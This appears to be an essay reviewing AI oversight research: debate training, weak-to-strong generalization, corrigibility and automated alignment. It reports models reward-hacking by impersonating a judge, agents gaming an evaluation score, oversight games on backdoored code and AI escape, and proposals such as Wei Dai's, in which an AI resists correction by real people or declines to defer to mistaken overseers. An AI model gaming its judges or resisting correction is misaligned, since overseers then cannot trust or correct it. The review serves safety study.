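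Elasky and colleagues measured the quality of rewards but didn't train on them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used rewards from a smaller, unchanging Gemini model to train another Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a criticism from a second copy of the model in training, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

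Without the critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. This is clear evidence that optimizing for a judge's verdict can make the verdict less reliable, at least when the judge is a weak AI.

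With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solutions didn't show the same tricks. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the correct answers. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but keeping accuracy near the peak for longer is more useful, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. Some of the delay in the decline may reflect slower training, since the debate version had a learning rate a quarter as large and used only half of its training data to improve solutions.

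The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited each criticism to 50 to 150 words. They think exploiting the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic often invented quotations and errors. Letting the first model reply made the judge more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy that training had achieved with the normal judge.

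In a separate test, the researchers trained the critic with the correct answers. It became good at recognising wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. This counts against the hope that truth is naturally easier to defend. A critic may know the right answer and still find no short argument that persuades this particular judge.

### Letting the systems settle their disagreement

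If debate rewards persuasion, perhaps the systems should try to agree instead. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 graduate-level questions on which two strong models had given different answers. In a debate, each model had to defend its first answer. In the collaborative version, the models had up to five turns to look for the source of their disagreement, and could adopt each other's answers. A weaker model then read the discussion and gave the final answer.

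The weak judges were right 62.1% of the time after collaboration, 57.0% after reading independent advice from both strong models, and 49.2% after debate. Exactly one of the two strong models had been right on each question, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. The debates therefore gave the judges no useful guidance on average.

But collaboration made the judge almost irrelevant. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the one judge whose choices the researchers counted accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. Always trusting the stronger model would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than collaboration did. Jiang and colleagues assume that the strong models are generally honest. If two dishonest models agreed on a false answer, a judge who accepts nearly every agreement would approve it. Collaboration may improve the answers of trustworthy systems, but the experiment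 provides no evidence that a weak judge can use it to supervise untrustworthy ones.

### How much weaker the judge can be

Truth had the clearest advantage when the judge could check the decisive point. For example, debaters could quote a hidden passage, and critics could show an input on which a program failed. The advantage was small or absent when weak judges read expert arguments they couldn't follow, as in the debates on graduate-level questions.

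The size of the gap between judge and system doesn't predict the outcome by itself. Kenton's 2024 study found that debate could reduce accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when judge and debaters were the same model. Carro and colleagues saw a similar pattern among AI judges, but their human judges still improved, even though they were presumably further behind the debaters than most of the AI judges were. Jiang and colleagues found that collaboration scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judges and about three points lower with stronger ones. The outcome seems to depend on the gap between the critic's and the judge's ability to spot an error, which Elasky and colleagues measured, and on the judge's ability to confirm the error.

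Better judges may need less help from AI. Jain and colleagues repeated their fact-checking experiments with improved raters, and accuracy without assistance rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. In the later round, the type of assistance that had worked best, showing raters evidence without the AI's verdict, made no significant difference. This is one of the few results on improving real judges. It suggests that idealizing the judge could provide some of the benefit that researchers now expect from AI assistance, though only on questions people can answer.

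Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If an overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11. The researchers had language models play four games against each other, and fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with a model's general rating. They then calculated how likely a chain of overseers is to succeed, where a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which in turn supervises one stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of four steps, each with an 85% chance, would have only a 52% chance overall.

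The table shows their estimates for a final system whose general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's, using the number of steps that gives the best result.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer through group discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the side with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
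| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge who picked sides at random would succeed 50% of the time. The estimates also fall further for larger gaps. They are extrapolated from simplified games between AI models instructed to deceive, and they treat each step in the chain as independent, so they are poor predictions of how often real oversight would fail. The fitted lines are more useful. On a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage. That is encouraging for attempts to solve the problem by improving the judge, although on another set of questions neither judges nor debaters improved much with ability.

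### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all of these tasks have answers that somebody can check, so the experiments test how accurately judges identify correct answers and provide hardly any evidence about how well they judge questions of value. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to value judgements, where persuasive or flattering arguments could be much harder to tell from sound ones.

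If researchers ran a debate about whether the pension reform is fair, they could count how many judges changed their minds but not how many reached better verdicts. They could still adapt the method Liu and colleagues used, because it doesn't require a right answer. They would add the same jargon to the case for the reform in some debates and to the case against it in others, then check whether judges favored the side with the jargon. Most people would count such a bias as an error whatever they think of the reform. The method would work much less well for a moving story about a builder's ruined back, because some judges would call the story a distraction and others would call it the most important fact in the debate.

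## Asking less of the judge, or relying on something else

Experiments have shown little about how well people judge questions of value, so some proposals have them judge narrower questions, such as whether a system is being honest with them. Others take part of the training signal from other sources, such as another AI, a written text or a measurable outcome.

### Judging whether the system stays correctable

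Christiano wanted people to judge mainly whether a system is corrigible, a term he uses broadly in *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible system helps its overseers find out whether they built the right AI and fix it if they didn't. It keeps them informed, helps them clarify what they want, and leaves them in control of their resources.

He argues that a system can learn this more easily than it can learn a person's values. You don't need an accurate model of someone to predict that they want a robot to stop when they press its off button. If a system is considering an action *because* it would mislead the user, predicting that the user would object is easy, and certainly easier than inventing the deception. Developers would also find out early how good these predictions are, since weak systems have to make them too.

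Asking only for this verdict avoids much of the trouble with inconsistency and reflection. People who disagree about when builders should retire can agree that the system mustn't hide the fund's accounts, and nobody has to know where a century of thought would lead them. The problem of persuasion is harder to avoid, because the judge still has to recognise manipulation. She needs some view of how people ought to influence one another to decide whether a system that steers her with carefully chosen truths is manipulating her.

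Christiano concedes that a system that has learned to be corrigible may stop being corrigible on unfamiliar inputs. He also reports Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might seem corrigible while it is weak, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, rather than be a separate rule it could reconsider. Neither had evidence from systems that powerful.

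### Deferring to people who are wrong

Letting people overrule an AI has a cost when they are mistaken. The *off-switch game*, a simple model of an AI that can ask before it acts, helps to show how large the cost is. Suppose an assistant could book Alice an expensive hotel, and the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking is worth 18, because Alice refuses whenever the booking would be bad for her. But if she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

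18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e,

which is less than 10 once e exceeds about 31%. An assistant that asks only because asking pays would then stop doing so.

Christiano's system is supposed to turn itself off simply because its overseer prefers that, so it would obey her even when she is mistaken. Wei Dai objects to this in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) because he thinks humans are rather bad at both strategy and philosophy. A corrigible AI would therefore often have to accept correction from people who are wrong about very important matters. If the AI is better at these subjects than they are, it's hard to say why it should defer to them.

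He also suspects that training an AI to be aligned could damage its philosophical reasoning. Nobody has settled what values are, so a competent philosopher should take several theories seriously, including some that imply serving humans is sometimes wrong. Training might push the AI towards a theory that makes obedience look safe, or teach it to hide its doubts. A commenter replied that one system could do philosophical research without acting on it, another could plan on people's behalf, and others could follow instructions, but wasn't sure whether the conflict would return. It seems likely to return at least in part, because people would still have to decide which of the first system's conclusions the others should act on.

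### The person who trains and the person who is served

In an earlier discussion with Wei Dai, Christiano separated two human roles in his scheme. A trainer teaches the system to reason in a corrigible way, because nobody understands such reasoning well enough to write it down. A user is the person whose wishes the finished system serves. In his example, the trainer is an engineer at Google and the user is a visitor to Google's website. The engineer trains the system to answer questions such as what an agent should do to be corrigible to Alice, the customer it is working for.

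Developers can select the engineer carefully, train her, and design the procedure to withstand her remaining weaknesses. A good enough theory of reasoning might even replace her. But a highly trained supervisor can't replace Alice, because the system is meant to help *her*. If an addictive product changes what Alice wants, even a system with a flawless training signal may serve the changed wishes. Christiano's suggestions for protecting her mostly lie outside training. They include research on how people deliberate well, safer default settings in products that could manipulate their users, and more influence for wise people.

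Wei Dai noticed that "corrigible" has changed its meaning by this point. Google's AI wouldn't give Alice its source code, explain how to hack into a bank, or let her modify it or shut it down. He suggested calling such an AI "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies". Someone at the company then has to decide which requests are acceptable, and that decision is again a judgment about values.

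An AI can also serve every user faithfully and still make the world worse. Wei Dai imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which someone creates an aligned AI that is extremely good at developing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody built the weapons, but if several countries have the AI, they may well build them anyway. A judge who asks only whether each AI is helping its user and remains correctable would still approve of every one.

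### Supervising only the next system

A judge who can't assess a system far more capable than she is might be able to assess one that is slightly more capable, then use its help with the next. The smaller gap should make it easier for her to see through a bad argument. Carlsmith points out that, at each step, developers still can't check whether an AI would refuse a real opportunity to seize control without giving it one. But an early success gives them a capable assistant for the next attempt and evidence that the method works.

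Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe how this could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. In their version of the plan, people and Agent N study whether Agent N+1 is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own objective, and combine their findings into an overall probability. If the developers find that probability acceptable, they deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

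Much of this work consists of "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement is systematically flawed on many of them. Researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much they can learn from the results about the AI they care about.

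Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose the chance that Agent N+1 is scheming starts at 50%, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely from an honest system as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results aren't evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 50 times as high, even if no single paper contains a mistake.

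Human researchers make such errors as well. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI-written research will be harder to catch, partly because training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes people tend to miss. Some errors will also be unlike human ones. For example, an AI might give a test file a name that reveals to the model being tested that the test is about scheming, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Other sciences correct many errors through iteration. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an ether carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment research, an error may not be discovered until a dangerous system has been released.

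This argument shows how the plan could go wrong, but its strength depends on how many of the necessary judgements people get systematically wrong, which nobody has measured. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring this on completed research projects whose results the AI hasn't seen. They also doubt that debate in its present form can solve the problem, because it breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain, interdependent findings. The other option they consider is to train AI on tasks people can judge and hope that it does equally well on the rest.

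### Generalizing from what people can judge

Some early results were encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that a model given third-grade problems as examples did almost as well on college problems as one given college problems. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a stronger model learns from labels that all come from a weaker model, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that a GPT-4-level model could learn from a GPT-2-level model and recover a substantial part of the difference in performance, as recounted in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026).

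A student can do better than the labels it learns from. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pension decisions and gets 50 wrong at random. The student does best by learning the rule behind the other 950, because the mistakes follow no pattern. Now suppose her 50 mistakes are all the cases that involve manual workers. The rule "what is right" then explains 950 labels, while "what this judge would say" explains all 1,000, so a capable student may well learn the second rule. In some theoretical explanations, the student does better than its teacher only because training stops before it has fully learned the teacher's errors.

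Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered*,

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score the student would reach if it trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.5 means that the student scores 70%.

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* compares human researchers with Claude agents on this measure, using a very small model as the teacher and a somewhat larger one as the student. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. In the example above, that would raise the student's score from about 65% to 79%. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain disappeared in production.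 Anthropic also found that the agents gamed the score in ways its researchers hadn't anticipated, and it considers designing good evaluations the main bottleneck. Calculating a PGR also requires the correct answers, so it can't be used on questions that people can't judge.

*Trust Functions* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that weakly supervised students in earlier research consistently did worse than students trained on correct answers, and it proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust. A model's own confidence is often a poor guide to which labels are right, because models can be very confident in fluent but wrong answers.

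*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that learn from easy questions or without human labels. Every method did worse when some feature other than truth stood out in the data, and many were overconfident on questions of value. Combining several predictors only partly helped. Such failures could go unnoticed where nobody has the right answers.

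*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows a reason to do without human labels and a limit on doing so. One task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people labelled the posts with perfect consistency but were right only 60% of the time. The model was capable of far better than human performance, but prompting it with labels like theirs didn't bring out its full ability. In another task, the researchers counted a poem as good if it mentioned the sun. The paper's label-free method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem suggested that rule.

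An idealized judge's view of fairness could be closer to the sun rule than developers hope. If her considered view differs from the idea of fairness the model learned from ordinary text, the model may apply the ordinary idea to the hard cases. Generalization avoids one danger, because a system can't win approval by misleading a judge about a case she never sees. But two rules can give the same answer in every case people are able to judge and still give different answers about whether it is wrong to delete one of two identical minds. If people's verdicts on such questions never settle, there may be no correct generalization.

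### Dividing the ratings between people and AI

Developers could also let an AI rate the cases it is good at and send people the rest. Jain and colleagues did this for fact-checking. They ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence. The AI was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences reduced the number of errors by about 30 and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

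The raters improved further when they could see the evidence the AI had found, raising combined accuracy to 91.3%. When they also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. This kind of help made experienced raters less accurate.

The scheme doesn't catch the AI rater's confident mistakes, because no person checks those sentences. These figures imply about 125 such mistakes, more than 60% of all the errors that remained before the raters received any help. If developers trained a system on the combined ratings, it could learn to produce the kind of falsehood that the AI rater confidently accepts. Using fewer human verdicts would therefore give the system more chances to exploit the AI rater, even though it would have fewer chances to persuade a person.

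High-quality human raters also supplied the labels that served as the answer key, which the researchers needed to choose the 62% threshold. People could supply such a key because the claims were factual. If the question were whether the pension reform is fair, an AI rater could still give the same verdict in 49 of 50 runs, but that would be no reason to prefer it to a divided human panel, because consistency wouldn't give it authority over the question.

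### Outcomes, written principles and a theory of philosophy

Some outcomes need no judge once someone has chosen them, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether the pension fund can pay in 2050. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported using Claude to train models against public benchmarks of faults such as deception and sycophancy. Nobody has to rule on each answer, but the people who built the benchmarks had to decide what counts as sycophancy, and Anthropic calls measuring success in alignment research "enormously challenging". A fixed test is consistent, and persuasion can't change its result. It can still have gaps, and training will exploit them much as it exploits a judge's weaknesses.

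Written principles cover more cases. Anthropic's constitution, for example, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. An AI can compare an answer with such a text, so people don't have to judge every case. Unlike the written goals that Bostrom criticised, these principles don't have to define a word like "happiness" formally before a language model can use it. But the model still has to interpret the word. If a constitution requires an AI to treat workers fairly, one model may conclude that everyone should retire at the same age, and another that everyone should have the same number of healthy years in retirement. Developers who prefer one reading have to judge the case themselves and add an example or a further principle.

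A constitution does let people make those judgements in a calmer setting, with time to compare cases. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues described a drafting process in which selected people deliberate and criticise an AI's draft. This would reduce careless inconsistency, but it wouldn't protect the drafters from a persuasive AI that helps them write. The researchers also expect people's values to change, so people would have to keep checking the result. Keeping the text fixed would preserve the drafters' mistakes, but revising it would require developers to decide which changes are improvements.

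Wei Dai's most ambitious suggestion is to work out what it means to do philosophy well and teach that to an AI, which could then discover for itself what is good. Shah thought it would be very hard to improve on thousands of years of human effort that had produced little consensus. Wei Dai answered that this effort is a tiny fraction of the thinking that is physically possible, and that few people had studied what philosophy *is*, as opposed to what is good. Shah did expect AI to become better than people at philosophy eventually.

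If this worked, the AI wouldn't depend on anybody's verdicts about particular cases. But someone has to recognise the right theory of philosophy, presumably by checking whether reasoning that people already admire is good by its standards. This is reflective equilibrium again, applied to methods of reasoning instead of moral cases, and it may be just as path dependent. Accepting a persuasive but mistaken theory would do unusual damage, since the AI would use it to settle everything else.

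### A final goal that refers to idealized people

Wei Dai's hybrid approach keeps human judgement as the standard but doesn't rely on any living person to supply it. The AI's final goal refers to the considered values of the emulated people in his proposal, and the AI learns from actual people only as a means to that goal.

Shah suggested in a summary that the AI could start to disregard real people once they contradicted each other. Wei Dai thought that would be too late, because everyone might have been corrupted in the same direction. He wanted the AI to estimate the idealized people's values as soon as it could, protect itself from real people in the meantime, and resist any attempt they made to change its final goal. An attack on a real judge would then corrupt some of the AI's evidence but not its goal.

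To make such estimates, one participant proposed a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to the results of calculations before they are finished. It could compare what the emulated people have said so far with what real people are saying, and forecast what the emulated people will say later. This requires enough of the simulation to learn from, and therefore an accurate emulation of a human being. Alternatively, the people in HCH could make the forecast by asking how a real person's circumstances differ from the ideal and whether something has compromised what that person says. This again relies on human judgement to decide what counts as compromised.

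The hybrid conflicts sharply with keeping AI correctable. An AI that resists people because they might be corrupt will also resist developers who find that the emulations are inaccurate or realise they chose the wrong idealization. Christiano thought amplification could be used to build an AI that is corrigible by idealized people, which would allow some correction, but not by living people. The commenter who argued with Bridgers saw an advantage in this kind of arrangement, since a real committee is easier to manipulate than one that exists only in the AI's predictions. Bridgers replied that giving up control is dangerous too, because an AI that predicts people perfectly might also learn to deceive them, and might behave differently once it is in use.

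Of all these proposals, the hybrid best protects against living judges being persuaded, but it also depends most on reflection reaching a definite end. If the emulated group, like the pension judge, reached opposite verdicts depending on which argument it heard first, the AI would have two final goals to choose between, and its designers would have taught it to distrust any living person who tried to settle the matter.
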